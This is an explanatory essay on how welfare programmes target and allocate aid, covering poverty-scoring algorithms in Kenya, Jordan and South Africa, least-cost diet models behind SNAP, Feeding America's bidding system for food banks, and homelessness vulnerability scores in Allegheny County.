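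The researchers had randomised which households got the money and when, so they could compare similar households with and without it. They used a generalized random forest, a machine learning method, to predict how much each household would consume without the transfer and how much the transfer would add. The predictions were based on the kind of traits a proxy means test uses. The researchers then compared the half of the sample with the lowest predicted consumption and the half with the largest predicted gains. A household could be in both halves.

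Consumption per person was 45 per cent lower in the most deprived half of households than in the half that gained most from the transfer. The transfer's effect on consumption was 64 per cent larger in the half that gained most. Households headed by middle-aged people tended to gain more, while those headed by young or old people were more likely to be deprived. Households that had applied for a loan in the past year also gained more, which suggests that some of them had a use for money they could not borrow.

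These averages make the choice look close. A gain to the most deprived half would have to count 1.64 times as much to make up for being smaller. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters in inverse proportion to what a person already has, and a person who consumes 45 per cent less would then get a weight of about 1.8. Haushofer and colleagues did a more detailed calculation, household by household, with a formula that also gives more weight to poorer people. Across the range of weights they considered conventional, the best selection included at least as many of the households that gained most as of the most deprived. (Other researchers work backwards, from the households a programme selects to the values its selection implies.)

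The results for food were less clear. On an index based on people's reports of going without food, the most deprived households seemed to gain more. Haushofer and colleagues distrust that result because every household got the same sum, so larger families received less per person. When they looked at each household's total food consumption instead, the trade-off between deprivation and gain returned.

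The study makes a good case for considering gains alongside deprivation, but few programmes could copy its method. Most have no experiment with thousands of households to learn from, and the simpler statistical methods that agencies generally use performed badly in the study. Ordinary regression picked households that it wrongly predicted would gain a great deal. Many people would also dislike how targeting by gains changes who gets help. A programme that followed the Kenyan predictions would favour people who could easily earn more, which is the opposite of what the Indonesian residents preferred.

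### Cars and electricity bills in Jordan

Jordan's Takaful programme uses poverty scoring on a national scale. The National Aid Fund launched it in 2019 with support from the World Bank, and it pays families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. The fund screens out families that fail basic eligibility rules, then ranks the rest with an algorithm. In *Jordan*, a Human Rights Watch interview, Toh and Braunschweiger (2023) report that the algorithm uses 57 indicators, including household size and whether a family owns a car, livestock or a business. Owning a car or using more electricity or water makes a family appear less needy.

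Human Rights Watch (2023) interviewed applicants, recipients, officials and activists, and analysed World Bank documents. It concluded that the ranking leaves out people in hardship, including owners of small businesses (AP, 2023). It also doubted that electricity and water use were reliable signs of wealth. A family that cannot afford a newer refrigerator or better insulation can have a high electricity bill, and a family in a remote village may need a car to get to work.

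Defenders of such indicators argue that families with cars are usually better off than families without them. That can be true across the country and still be badly wrong about one family, as the motorbike was about household D. Interviews are a good way to discover such errors, but to learn how common they are, researchers would need a survey of what families consume, as in Indonesia.

The World Bank has acknowledged problems with this kind of targeting, according to Human Rights Watch, but argues that the technologies it finances will make targeting more accurate and reliable. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to move towards universal social protection instead. More accurate data would help families the algorithm has misjudged, but not those who are poor by any measure and rank just below the last family the budget can cover. Universal payments would help both groups, but they would cost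 much more in total or have to be much smaller.

### Bank records and an applicant's word in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant relies on checks of applicants' bank accounts and government records instead of an estimate from household traits. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it now pays 370 rand a month to adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. An applicant declares her income and answers a questionnaire. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then checks government databases and asks her bank how much money came into her account that month. If the total is above 624 rand, she does not get the grant, whatever she has declared.

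The regulations call these checks a "proxy means test", but the checks involve no regression. SASSA treats money entering an account as income. If a woman with no earnings receives 700 rand from her brother to pay for a funeral, she loses that month's grant.

Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in court. Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). He held that income means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and that financial support means regular support to which the person has a right. One-off gifts and money that someone is holding for a relative count as neither.

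Twala found both kinds of check unlawful. All sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on the tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records after their circumstances had changed. The government argued that applicants should keep their details up to date, but Twala called this absurd because the databases belong to the government. The bank check counted every deposit regardless of its purpose, and SASSA's own reports had described it as a blunt instrument. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence, so people wrongly rejected on the basis of these records had no good way to correct the mistake.

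A research unit at the University of Cape Town estimated in 2021 that the system was wrongly rejecting 35 per cent of eligible applicants, or about 4.5 million of 13 million. It based the estimate on the rate at which people move in and out of work and the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old. It did not count actual mistakes, so the true rate could be quite different.

The National Treasury defended the checks as the most reliable proof of income, and said that not counting gifts and loans as income could cost up to 60 billion rand more a year. This was a serious argument, because people have a reason to understate their income and SASSA cannot visit millions of applicants. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, and he allowed SASSA to keep asking applicants about gifts. But he concluded that the government had kept the checks in order to pay fewer people.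 The government estimated that as many as 18.3 million people had incomes below the threshold, but it had budgeted for no more than 10.5 million.

The evidence that the checks excluded eligible people is stronger than the evidence that officials intended this, since an agency can also keep a bad test because it has nothing better. Twala's order would leave SASSA with the applicant's declaration and the questionnaire, and he did not explain how SASSA should catch people who lie. SASSA could address many of his objections by asking applicants about the deposits a check flagged, but it would need someone to read the answers.

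In April 2022 the government lowered the threshold from 595 rand to 350, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. It changed other rules at the same time, so the threshold may not explain the whole drop. After another lawsuit, the government raised the threshold to 624 rand, which matched the food poverty line for 2021. By 2023 that line had risen to 760 rand but the threshold had not changed, so an applicant had to be poorer than before to qualify. Twala ordered the government to plan increases in both the threshold and the grant, and to accept applications in person as well as online.

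The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury put the cost of a higher grant and threshold at 93 to 139 billion rand a year. Counsel for SASSA said that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", because about 15 million people were on the system. He accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said that those people could appeal. The campaigners answered that the databases had an error rate of 33 per cent and that 99 per cent of appeals failed, according to Roberts (2026). If both figures are right, the appeals were probably not catching the errors, since so high a failure rate would otherwise require nearly all the rejections to be correct.

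The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November, as Damons reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. A permanent basic income policy is on hold until the court decides, because officials modelled it on the grant and may have to rewrite it.

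## Food: least-cost diets and systems of choice

The threshold for South Africa's grant once matched the national food poverty line, which is the price of enough food to meet a person's daily energy needs. A line like this is a minimum computed from what a body requires and what that would cost to buy.

In *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), the American economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest combination of 77 foods, at 1939 prices, that would meet nine requirements for energy, protein, vitamins and minerals. *Stigler's Nutrition Model*, a coded version of the problem from GAMS, specifies that the diet is for a moderately active man who weighs 154 pounds.

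### The cheapest adequate diet

Let xⱼ be the amount of food j in the diet, pⱼ its price, aᵢⱼ the amount of nutrient i in a unit of it, and bᵢ the amount of that nutrient a person needs. The problem is to

minimise p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≥ bᵢ for every nutrient i, with no xⱼ below zero.

This is a linear programme, because cost and nutrients both rise in proportion to the amounts.

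Suppose there are only two foods, and a person needs at least 2,400 calories and 75 grams of protein a day. A portion of rice costs 20 cents and has 400 calories and 5 grams of protein. A portion of beans costs 30 cents and has 300 calories and 15 grams of protein. (The figures are invented.) With r portions of rice and b of beans, the cheapest diet minimises 20r + 30b subject to 400r + 300b ≥ 2,400 and 5r + 15b ≥ 75. It lies at one of the three corners of the region that these limits allow.

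| Diet | Calories | Protein | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 portions of rice | 6,000 | 75 g | $3.00 |
| 3 portions of rice and 4 of beans | 2,400 | 75 g | $1.80 |
| 8 portions of beans | 2,400 | 120 g | $2.40 |

The mixed diet is the cheapest. At that corner, each extra gram of protein required would add 1⅓ cents to the cost of the diet, and each extra 100 calories would add 3⅓ cents. These two rates determine whether adding a third food would lower the cost. A portion of chicken with 200 calories and 25 grams of protein is worth 40 cents at these rates, so the cheapest diet includes chicken only if a portion costs less than that, regardless of how much the person likes chicken.

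The same arithmetic makes least-cost diets monotonous even when the shop sells thousands of foods, because with nine requirements there is always a cheapest diet that uses no more than nine of them. Stigler's had five: wheat flour, dried navy beans, cabbage, spinach and evaporated milk, with more than five pounds of beans a week. He wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Official low-cost diets of the time cost about twice as much, and Stigler thought the difference paid for palatability, variety and prestige. He objected to dieticians presenting those things as part of a scientific minimum, not to people wanting them.

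George Dantzig, who invented the standard method for solving linear programmes, tested it on Stigler's problem. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls that nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 working days to find the true minimum, $39.69 a year. Stigler had reached $39.93 by trial and ingenuity.

In the early 1950s Dantzig tried to plan his own weight-loss diet with a computer. He limited the calories and maximised fullness, which he measured by the weight of food without its water. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as having no water. After he removed vinegar, the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three and got two pounds of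 bran a day, then capped the bran and got two pounds of molasses. His wife eventually took the useful ideas from the computer's menus and wrote her own, and he lost 22 pounds on them.

### The Thrifty Food Plan

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses a descendant of Stigler's model to set benefits in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps. A household gets the maximum benefit for its size minus 30 per cent of its net income. The maximum is based on the cost of a model diet, the Thrifty Food Plan.

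Stigler minimised cost. USDA treats cost as a limit and minimises something else, as Wilde and Fryling (2025), in *Updated Interactive Thrifty Food Plan (TFP) Calculator*, explain. If x is the model diet, divided into 97 categories of food, and c is what Americans with healthy diets eat on average, the problem is to

minimise the distance between x and c

subject to a cost limit and to requirements for energy, nutrients, food groups and what USDA calls practicality.

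The idea is that people will find a diet more familiar, and perhaps like it better, if it is closer to what they already eat.

In the rice and beans example, people's habits affect the solution only as far as the cost limit exceeds the price of the cheapest adequate diet. Suppose people usually eat four portions of rice, two of beans and one of chicken, and chicken costs $1. That diet has exactly 2,400 calories and 75 grams of protein, and it costs $2.40. If the model must keep to 2,400 calories and the cost limit is $2.40, the solution is the diet people already eat. If the limit is $1.80, the only adequate diet within it is the three portions of rice and four of beans, whatever people usually eat. If the limit is $2.10 and the model minimizes the sum of squared differences in portions from the usual diet, the solution is halfway between the two, with half a portion of chicken.

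Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt USDA's model in *Variations on the Thrifty Food Plan* and found that its solution used only 29 of the 97 food categories and differed greatly from what people eat. The cost limit and the food-group requirements affected the solution more than the goal of staying close to current diets did. Relaxing some food-group requirements, such as the one for dairy, would make the plan cheaper, while bringing it closer to what people eat would make it more expensive.

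Wants also enter through the practicality limits, which cap items such as eggs, beans, lentils and breakfast foods to rule out impractical amounts, as Dantzig's wife did with the bran. Wilde and Fryling compare four versions of the model for adult women, adding one set of requirements at a time, and the official version, with the practicality limits, costs the most. But the model uses an average eater's wants, so a household that can't digest milk gets the same maximum benefit as one that can.

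That is easier to accept because the plan sets only the benefit amount. SNAP has long excluded alcohol and most hot meals, but households could otherwise buy almost any food they liked and did not have to follow the model diet.

When USDA revised the Thrifty Food Plan in 1999 and 2006, it kept the plan's inflation-adjusted cost constant and found a diet within that limit. In 2021 its researchers concluded that the limit was too low to buy an adequate diet, and they raised it until the model had a solution. The new limit for a woman aged 20 to 50 was $6.83 a day. Maximum SNAP benefits rose by an average of 21 per cent.

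Critics could fairly ask how much of that increase came from nutrition and how much from the choice of requirements. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that USDA had begun the revision without a charter, a full management plan or a dedicated project manager, and had replaced formal peer review with a limited internal one. But USDA's *Thrifty Food Plan, 2021* (2021) came with its data and code, so outsiders can change a requirement and see how the cost changes, which few of the home care formulas allow.

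In July 2025, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (U.S. Congress, 2025), which allows USDA to re-evaluate the plan from 1 October 2027 but not to raise its cost as a result. USDA's guidance, *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025), confirms that limit. Each October the cost will rise with the general consumer price index. If food prices rise by 4 per cent a year and general prices by 2 per cent, the benefit will buy about 9 per cent less food after five years. FRAC, an anti-hunger advocacy group, cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that the provision will reduce benefits by $37 billion over a decade.

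A legislature is entitled to decide how much to spend. But if new dietary guidance ever makes every adequate diet cost more than the fixed sum, the model will have no solution until USDA relaxes a requirement. The plan USDA then publishes would still look like a finding about what people need.

### Food banks that bid

SNAP gives people money for food, while Feeding America, a national charity, divides truckloads of food from manufacturers and supermarkets among more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it used a formula to do this. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017), written by an economist who helped replace the formula, explains that each food bank had a "Goal Factor", roughly its area's share of the nation's poor. The food bank that had received least relative to its Goal Factor got the next offer and had four to six hours to accept. If it refused, the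 charity still counted the load as food it had received.

This system divided food, by weight, almost exactly in proportion to measured need. A food bank with 1 per cent more need got 1.01 per cent more food. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what food banks had, knew little about the rest, and counted a pound of crisps the same as a pound of peanut butter. It offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, whose warehouse was already full of them.

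A committee of food bank directors, charity staff and academics designed the replacement, the Choice System, in which food banks bid for truckloads of food with an internal currency called shares. John Arnold, a director on the committee, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," but he later became one of the system's keenest users.

Need still determines each food bank's budget. Feeding America first handed out shares in proportion to the Goal Factor, and every midnight it redistributes the shares spent that day by the same rule. If food banks spend 10,000 shares on Monday, one with 1 per cent of the network's measured need receives 100 of them that night. Bids are sealed, so a large food bank can't have an employee wait and outbid a small one at the last second. The highest bidder pays what it bid. Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest or split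 a load. Bids can go as low as minus 2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking food that nobody wants.

A director who exaggerates her need for pasta spends shares she could have used to bid on rice. Her bid is therefore better evidence of her need than a request would be, although a bidder who pays her own bid does best to offer a little less than the load is worth to her. Prendergast argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, which weakens that incentive, but the committee preferred a rule that was easier to understand.

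The bids showed how much food banks valued different foods, which the formula had missed. Between 2005 and 2011 a food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Food banks already had so much produce from local donors that another truckload was worth almost nothing to them, so the low price does not mean that hungry people dislike vegetables. Some food banks saved their shares for cereal and pasta, and others bought cheap food in bulk. Those that favoured cheap food got 66 per cent more of it than they would have under the old system, and 10 per cent more expensive food. This was partly because better-supplied food banks left shares unspent and prices fell.

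*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022) estimates that reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year, and that small food banks got 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones with little loss of nutrition. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds. The paper's 2016 draft reports that supply rose by 50 million pounds in the first seven months, from a base of about 140 million. The new system probably contributed to such a sudden increase, but no second network kept the old system for comparison.

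The draft also reports that a food bank with 10 per cent more measured need now gets only 4.3 per cent more food. At that rate, one with twice the need gets only about 35 per cent more. This is a failure of targeting if the Goal Factor measures need accurately. Prendergast's explanation is that large food banks have more donors of their own, so they buy better food or save their shares. If he is right, the old formula overestimated what they needed from Feeding America, and their bids corrected the error.

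Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, used bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate both systems, and estimates that the change did as much good as 32.7 per cent more food would have. On average, 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off. About 36 per cent of the gain came from letting them show how badly they wanted a load, and 48 per cent from offering many loads at once. In the simulated queue, food banks were roughly three times as willing to accept whatever they were offered, because they didn't know when the next offer would arrive. A charity that treated those acceptances as revealed preference would have wrongly concluded that it was giving food banks what they wanted. Altmann had to infer what was in each warehouse, so the exact percentages depend on his model.

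The auctions still take place twice a day, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), but food banks do the bidding, not hungry people. A food bank may bid low for milk because its clients have plenty or because its refrigerator is full. The food then goes to local pantries, and someone who collects a pre-packed bag there has had no say in choosing it.

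### Models that vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, faced a similar choice on a smaller scale. Its volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve poor people. A dispatcher had to choose which organisation received each load, and the nearest was rarely the neediest. In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff together built a rule for choosing recipients.

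Each participant first built a model of her own judgement. She saw pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and time since their last donation, and chose which should get the food. A program estimated the weight she gave each feature. She could also write her own scoring rule and keep whichever model represented her better. When a donation came in, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

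With three recipients, a Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for a third. Suppose three models rank a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, while two rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The pantry wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five models ranked the shelter first. If the school drops out, each first place is worth 1 point and the shelter wins by 3 to 2. The method favours recipients that few people object to, which may suit a charity that depends on goodwill, but the result can depend on whether a recipient with no chance of winning is included. *AllotNet* warns that a Borda count can even rank first an option that harms a minority.

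The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, giving the charity's staff the most weight and donors the least. When the researchers ran the combined model on past donations, it sent more food to areas with high poverty and poor access to food than the dispatchers had, without much longer journeys. Most participants felt that their models represented them, and the exercise also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions. This is encouraging evidence that ordinary participants can write such a rule, though the group was small and testing the model on past donations can't show whether it would improve anyone's diet.

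A much larger survey found a similar willingness to give up some efficiency. GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for SNAP, advertises in several languages. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, showed that advertising for the most enrolments per dollar reached disproportionately few Spanish speakers, because they cost more to reach. The 1,532 Americans surveyed generally preferred fewer total enrolments if that meant enrolling more Spanish speakers.

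### Food, vouchers or cash

Suppose a family would buy 20 kilograms of rice a month anyway, and a charity gives it 15. The family can buy the other 5 and spend the savings on whatever it likes, so the rice is as good as money. If the charity gives it 30 kilograms, the family has to eat more rice than it would have chosen, or sell some. Economists therefore expect food and cash to have different effects only when the gift contains more of some food than people would have bought themselves.

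A trial in Mexico broadly fits this prediction. The government randomly assigned poor villages to receive a monthly food basket, cash or nothing. *Testing Paternalism* (Cunha 2014) found little evidence that the basket raised total food consumption more than the cash did, though it changed which foods some households ate. Households given cash did not spend it on alcohol and tobacco, although supporters of food aid had feared they would.

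Other trials found larger differences in diet. *Cash, Food, or Vouchers?* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) compared $40 a month in northern Ecuador given as cash, as supermarket vouchers, or as a basket of rice, lentils, oil and sardines. All three improved people's diets. The basket added the most calories and the vouchers added the most variety, but the basket cost much more to deliver. *The Impact of Cash and Food Transfers* (Hoddinott, Sandström and Upton, 2018) found that households in Niger given food ate better than those given cash, both in the lean season and after the harvest. The cash households spent more on farming. Food was the better choice there for a programme meant to improve diets that season, but farmers who invested in the next year's crop may have had good reason to.

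Delivery can matter as much as choice. Indonesia used to distribute subsidised rice through local officials, who often spread it among more families than the rules allowed. *Electronic Food Vouchers* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) covers 105 districts where the government randomised the timing of a switch to vouchers for rice and eggs. Eligible households in the voucher districts received 46 per cent more assistance and ate more egg protein. Among the poorest 15 per cent of households, poverty fell by a fifth. Most of these gains came from aid reaching eligible households, so they are weak evidence about the value of choosing eggs over rice.

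The effect of choice is also difficult to isolate in food pantries. *A Novel Food Pantry Program* (Martin, Wu and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in Hartford, Connecticut, that randomly assigned 228 people to ordinary pantries or to Freshplace, where they chose their own food. Over a year, Freshplace members were less than half as likely to have very low food security, which roughly means having to skip meals or go hungry, and they ate about one more serving of fruit and vegetables a day. But they also met regularly with a project manager who helped them set goals and find other services, so a pantry that only let people choose their food should expect smaller benefits.

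### What food stamps may buy

USDA used to refuse requests from states and cities to bar the purchase of sugary drinks with food stamps, including Minnesota's in 2004 and New York City's in 2010. It began to agree in 2025, and by the end of that year it had approved restrictions in 18 states. The first five, in Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Utah and West Virginia, took effect on 1 January 2026. West Virginia excludes soda, Nebraska excludes soda and energy drinks, and Indiana excludes soft drinks and candy. Iowa goes further and excludes most foods on which the state charges sales tax.

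Supporters of restrictions on SNAP purchases argue that a nutrition programme should not pay for products that damage health. Opponents say the rules intrude on poor people's choices, and shopkeepers have to sort thousands of products into permitted and forbidden. Whether the rules improve anyone's diet depends on how people spend the rest of their money. A family that spends $500 a month on food, $300 of it from SNAP, can pay for soda out of the other $200 and buy the same things as before.

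People don't always treat SNAP benefits and cash as interchangeable, though. *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) used purchase data from a grocery chain and found that households spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra SNAP dollar on food, far more than from an extra dollar of cash. If families mentally set the benefit aside for groceries, restricting what it can buy could affect what they eat.

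The most direct experimental evidence predates the state limits. Harnack, Oakes and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Subsidies and Prohibitions on Nutrition in a Food Benefit Program*, gave 279 low-income adults around Minneapolis a food benefit on a debit card for 12 weeks. One group got a 30 per cent bonus on fruit and vegetables, another could not use the card for sugary drinks, sweet baked goods or candy, a third had both the bonus and the ban, and a fourth had neither. The group with both consumed fewer calories and fewer sweet foods than the group with neither, and its overall diet quality improved. The bonus or the ban alone had smaller effects. None of the participants was on SNAP when the trial began, and three months is too short to show an effect on weight or diabetes.

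The states have not paired their bans with such a bonus, so the ban-only group is a better guide to what they should expect. USDA requires them to evaluate the restrictions, but card records alone will be misleading, because soda will disappear from them even if families keep buying it with cash. An evaluation would need to record everything households eat or buy and compare the results with those for similar households in states without a ban.

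## Housing: vulnerability scores and applicants' choices

A housing office can't divide one flat among several households the way a food programme can give everyone a little less when it runs short. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, about 800 places in long-term housing programmes became available in 2019. Staff assessed more than 2,000 eligible homeless households that year, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), so there weren't enough places for most of them.

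The most intensive housing programme for homeless people is permanent supportive housing, which combines a subsidised long-term home with a case manager. Rapid rehousing helps with the rent for a limited time. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development helps pay for these programmes and requires local homeless services to use an assessment tool that puts the most vulnerable people first.

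### Seventeen points

The Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) has been the most common tool for much of the past decade. OrgCode, a consultancy, and Community Solutions, a charity, launched it in 2013 to replace queues that rewarded people for arriving first or behaving well. It was free, and anyone could use it without training.

The second version of OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), for single adults, has 27 questions that an interviewer reads aloud. Most need only a yes, a no or a number. The person can refuse to answer any of them, and the score depends entirely on her answers. A score of 3 or less out of 17 leads to no housing, 4 to 7 to an assessment for rapid rehousing, and 8 or more to an assessment for permanent supportive housing. Many communities also used the score to order the queue.

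Suppose Denise is 62 and has slept in her car for 14 months. She gets one point each for her age, for sleeping outside a shelter and for having been homeless for over a year. She gets one more point each for her asthma, a debt to her old landlord, the break-up that left her homeless, and having no activities she enjoys, which brings her to 7. She has refused to answer the questions about drinking and mental health. If she admits that drinking once got her thrown out of a flat, she reaches 8. If she also admits that depression has made it hard to keep a home, she gets a point for that and a bonus point for having physical, mental and substance problems together, which brings her to 10. Telling a stranger these two things would move her into the group considered for permanent housing.

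The points are also crude. Someone who has had four contacts with emergency services in six months gets one point, the same as someone who has had forty. The only question about the kind of housing programme a person would like is whether they would be interested in a place in one for people with HIV or AIDS. A yes adds a point for poor physical health, so the scoring treats a stated want as a sign of poor health.

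### Why the authors withdrew it

The evidence that the score predicts outcomes is mixed. The National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022), an American advocacy group, cites one study in which the youth version predicted who would return to homelessness and another in which the adult version did not. It also reports that some answers may vary with the interviewer, and that at least three studies found unintended racial disparities.

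Returns to homelessness are an awkward test of a vulnerability score, because the score can affect who gets housing. If a high score gets someone a permanent home, she may never return to a shelter, and her score will then look like a false alarm even if she would have returned without the home. This problem is likely to be common, since Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that 16 American communities appeared to follow the scoring guidelines when matching people to housing.

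The racial gap is easier to see in Allegheny County, which used the VI-SPDAT until August 2020. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults there. Under the VI-SPDAT, white people averaged 8.4 points and Black people 7.5. Staff treated people with the same score alike, but 17.6 per cent of white people's assessments led to a place in a programme, compared with 14.5 per cent of Black people's. (Priority rules can widen such gaps as the supply of homes shrinks.)

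A lower average score does not prove bias, since one group could be at less risk. Cheng and colleagues therefore rescored the old cases with the county's newer tool, which predicts harm from records. Among the people this tool rated at highest risk, white people had still been more likely to get a housing place. If the newer tool measures danger well, this suggests that the VI-SPDAT missed some Black people in serious danger. Homeless Hub (2021) published a plausible explanation, that people who distrust the health system and the police may be reluctant to report behaviour that would earn them points.

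OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. In a later statement, it accepted that the tool had not been designed with racial or gender equity in mind, and regretted having let communities use it without training. But it blamed much of the trouble on communities treating the VI-SPDAT as a full assessment, when it was meant to decide who should get one. OrgCode also said it had been advised that scoring people by race or gender would break fair housing law.

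The complaint about misuse is only partly fair. The form states that it informs decisions and does not make them, but it also prints a recommendation beside each range of scores. OrgCode's *VI-SPDAT and Rapid Re-Housing Recommendations* had also promoted the tools as part of a strategy that "objectively determines who needs to be served in which order". A busy housing office could reasonably have taken these as permission to rank people.

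No single tool has replaced the VI-SPDAT. Few communities took up version 3, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), which opens by asking whether people can find food, water and a toilet on most days. Part of Oregon developed its own tool in 2022, which Portland State University HRAC's *Coordinated Entry Tool Assessment* describes as an attempt at a more equitable one. Los Angeles now uses the VI-SPDAT score to decide eligibility but no longer to order the queue. It has also commissioned a revised version, the subject of USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023). Santa Clara County, California, was still using the old tool in 2024. Under its instructions, in Bitfocus's *VI-SPDAT* (2022), staff may not tell people their scores. If someone scores 3 or less, staff are to present the result as a sign of the person's skills and ability.

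### Predicting harm from records

Allegheny County does not ask most applicants these questions. Its Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) uses a person's history in a county database to give them a score from 1 to 10. The current version, in use since August 2025, predicts four things that could happen in the next year if the person does not get housing: a stay in a psychiatric ward, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and further homelessness, meaning a shelter stay or contact with street outreach workers.

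According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), analysts began with 796 possible inputs, of which 316 concerned mental health and addiction and 246 concerned criminal charges and jail. The rest covered earlier homelessness, physical health, child welfare, benefits and demographics. For each of the four harms, the analysts selected the most useful inputs and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

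Each model rates a person from 1 to 20, and the county converts the ratings to points. A rating of 20 earns 5 points and a rating between 5 and 9 earns 1, but points for homelessness count triple. A man with a 20 for homelessness and a 6 on each of the other three ratings has 15 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 18 points, the same total as a man with a 6 for homelessness and a 20 on each of the others (3 + 5 + 5 + 5). The county then ranks the totals and divides them into ten bands.

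The analysts trained the models only on people who had not been given housing, so that they would not mistake the effects of housing for low risk. The county houses high-risk people first, so too few of them remained in the data, and the analysts gave extra weight to those who did. If people with a certain profile had an 80 per cent chance of getting a place, only one in five stayed in the data, and the usual form of this method counts each of them five times. The correction works if the person who missed out resembles the four who were housed, but it could fail if she missed out for a reason the analysts did not record, such as having a sister who took her in.

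The table compares the tools. The first two columns of figures give the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a person who later suffers the harm than to a person who doesn't, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing at random. The last three columns show how many people suffered the harm.

| Harm within a year | VI-SPDAT ranks a pair correctly | AHA ranks a pair correctly | Top tenth by VI-SPDAT | Top tenth by AHA | Everyone assessed |
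|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric stay | 59% | 71% | 19% | 29% | 12% |
| Jail booking | 57% | 72% | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Four or more emergency visits | 57% | 66% | 22% | 46% | 24% |
| Further homelessness | 52% | 68% | 31% | 58% | 32% |

The people with the highest VI-SPDAT scores were no more likely than average to remain homeless. This may slightly understate the VI-SPDAT's accuracy if the figures include people whom the county housed because of their scores. The AHA clearly predicts these harms better, but it is far from precise, since 42 per cent of the people in its top tenth had no further recorded homelessness.

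The choice of which harms to predict also changes who gets a home. For five years, until 2025, the AHA did not try to predict further homelessness, and it ranked pairs of applicants correctly on that outcome only 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Adding homelessness to the predicted harms favours men, 38 per cent of whom were homeless again within a year, compared with 26 per cent of women. Among single people with the top score, the share of women falls from 30 to 23 per cent. The county concludes that the update does not substantially shift the allocation, but it could matter to a woman who drops out of the top band.

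The county's documents are unclear about whether the model uses race. The FAQs state that it does not, but the methodology report, published the same month, lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic inputs, and the homelessness model kept 29 of the 30.

### What a record leaves out

Applicants had good reasons to welcome the switch from the VI-SPDAT interview to records. The interview was supposed to take seven minutes, but former clients in Allegheny County described one that took 45 minutes and made them relive traumatic events. With records, applicants also don't have to admit to a drinking problem to get a point for it, and needs are harder to exaggerate.

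But the AHA can count only harm that leaves a record. A man who sleeps in a van, avoids hospitals and has never been arrested will appear to be at low risk, especially if he is too frightened to ask anyone for help. The psychiatric and emergency models were trained only on data from people enrolled in Medicaid. A past arrest can raise a person's priority for housing, which may help people the police stop often but not neighbours in equal trouble whom the police ignore.

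Applicants can't opt out of being scored if there is enough data to score them. If an applicant's account of her situation doesn't match her score, staff can bring her case to a conference, and a coordinator makes the final referral. Her account therefore matters only if a staff member hears it and thinks it important enough to act on.

People with thin records and some others, including people fleeing domestic violence, answer a shorter questionnaire instead. Its designers used a statistical model to weight the answers that earlier applicants had given to the VI-SPDAT. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the shorter questionnaire ranks pairs correctly 70 to 78 per cent of the time for the first three harms, against 74 to 84 per cent for models based on records and 57 to 59 per cent for the VI-SPDAT. Most of the record-based models' improvement over the VI-SPDAT on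 those harms thus seems to come from weighting the answers better, which the county could have done while still asking people about themselves. For further homelessness, though, the shorter questionnaire ranks only 55 per cent of pairs correctly.

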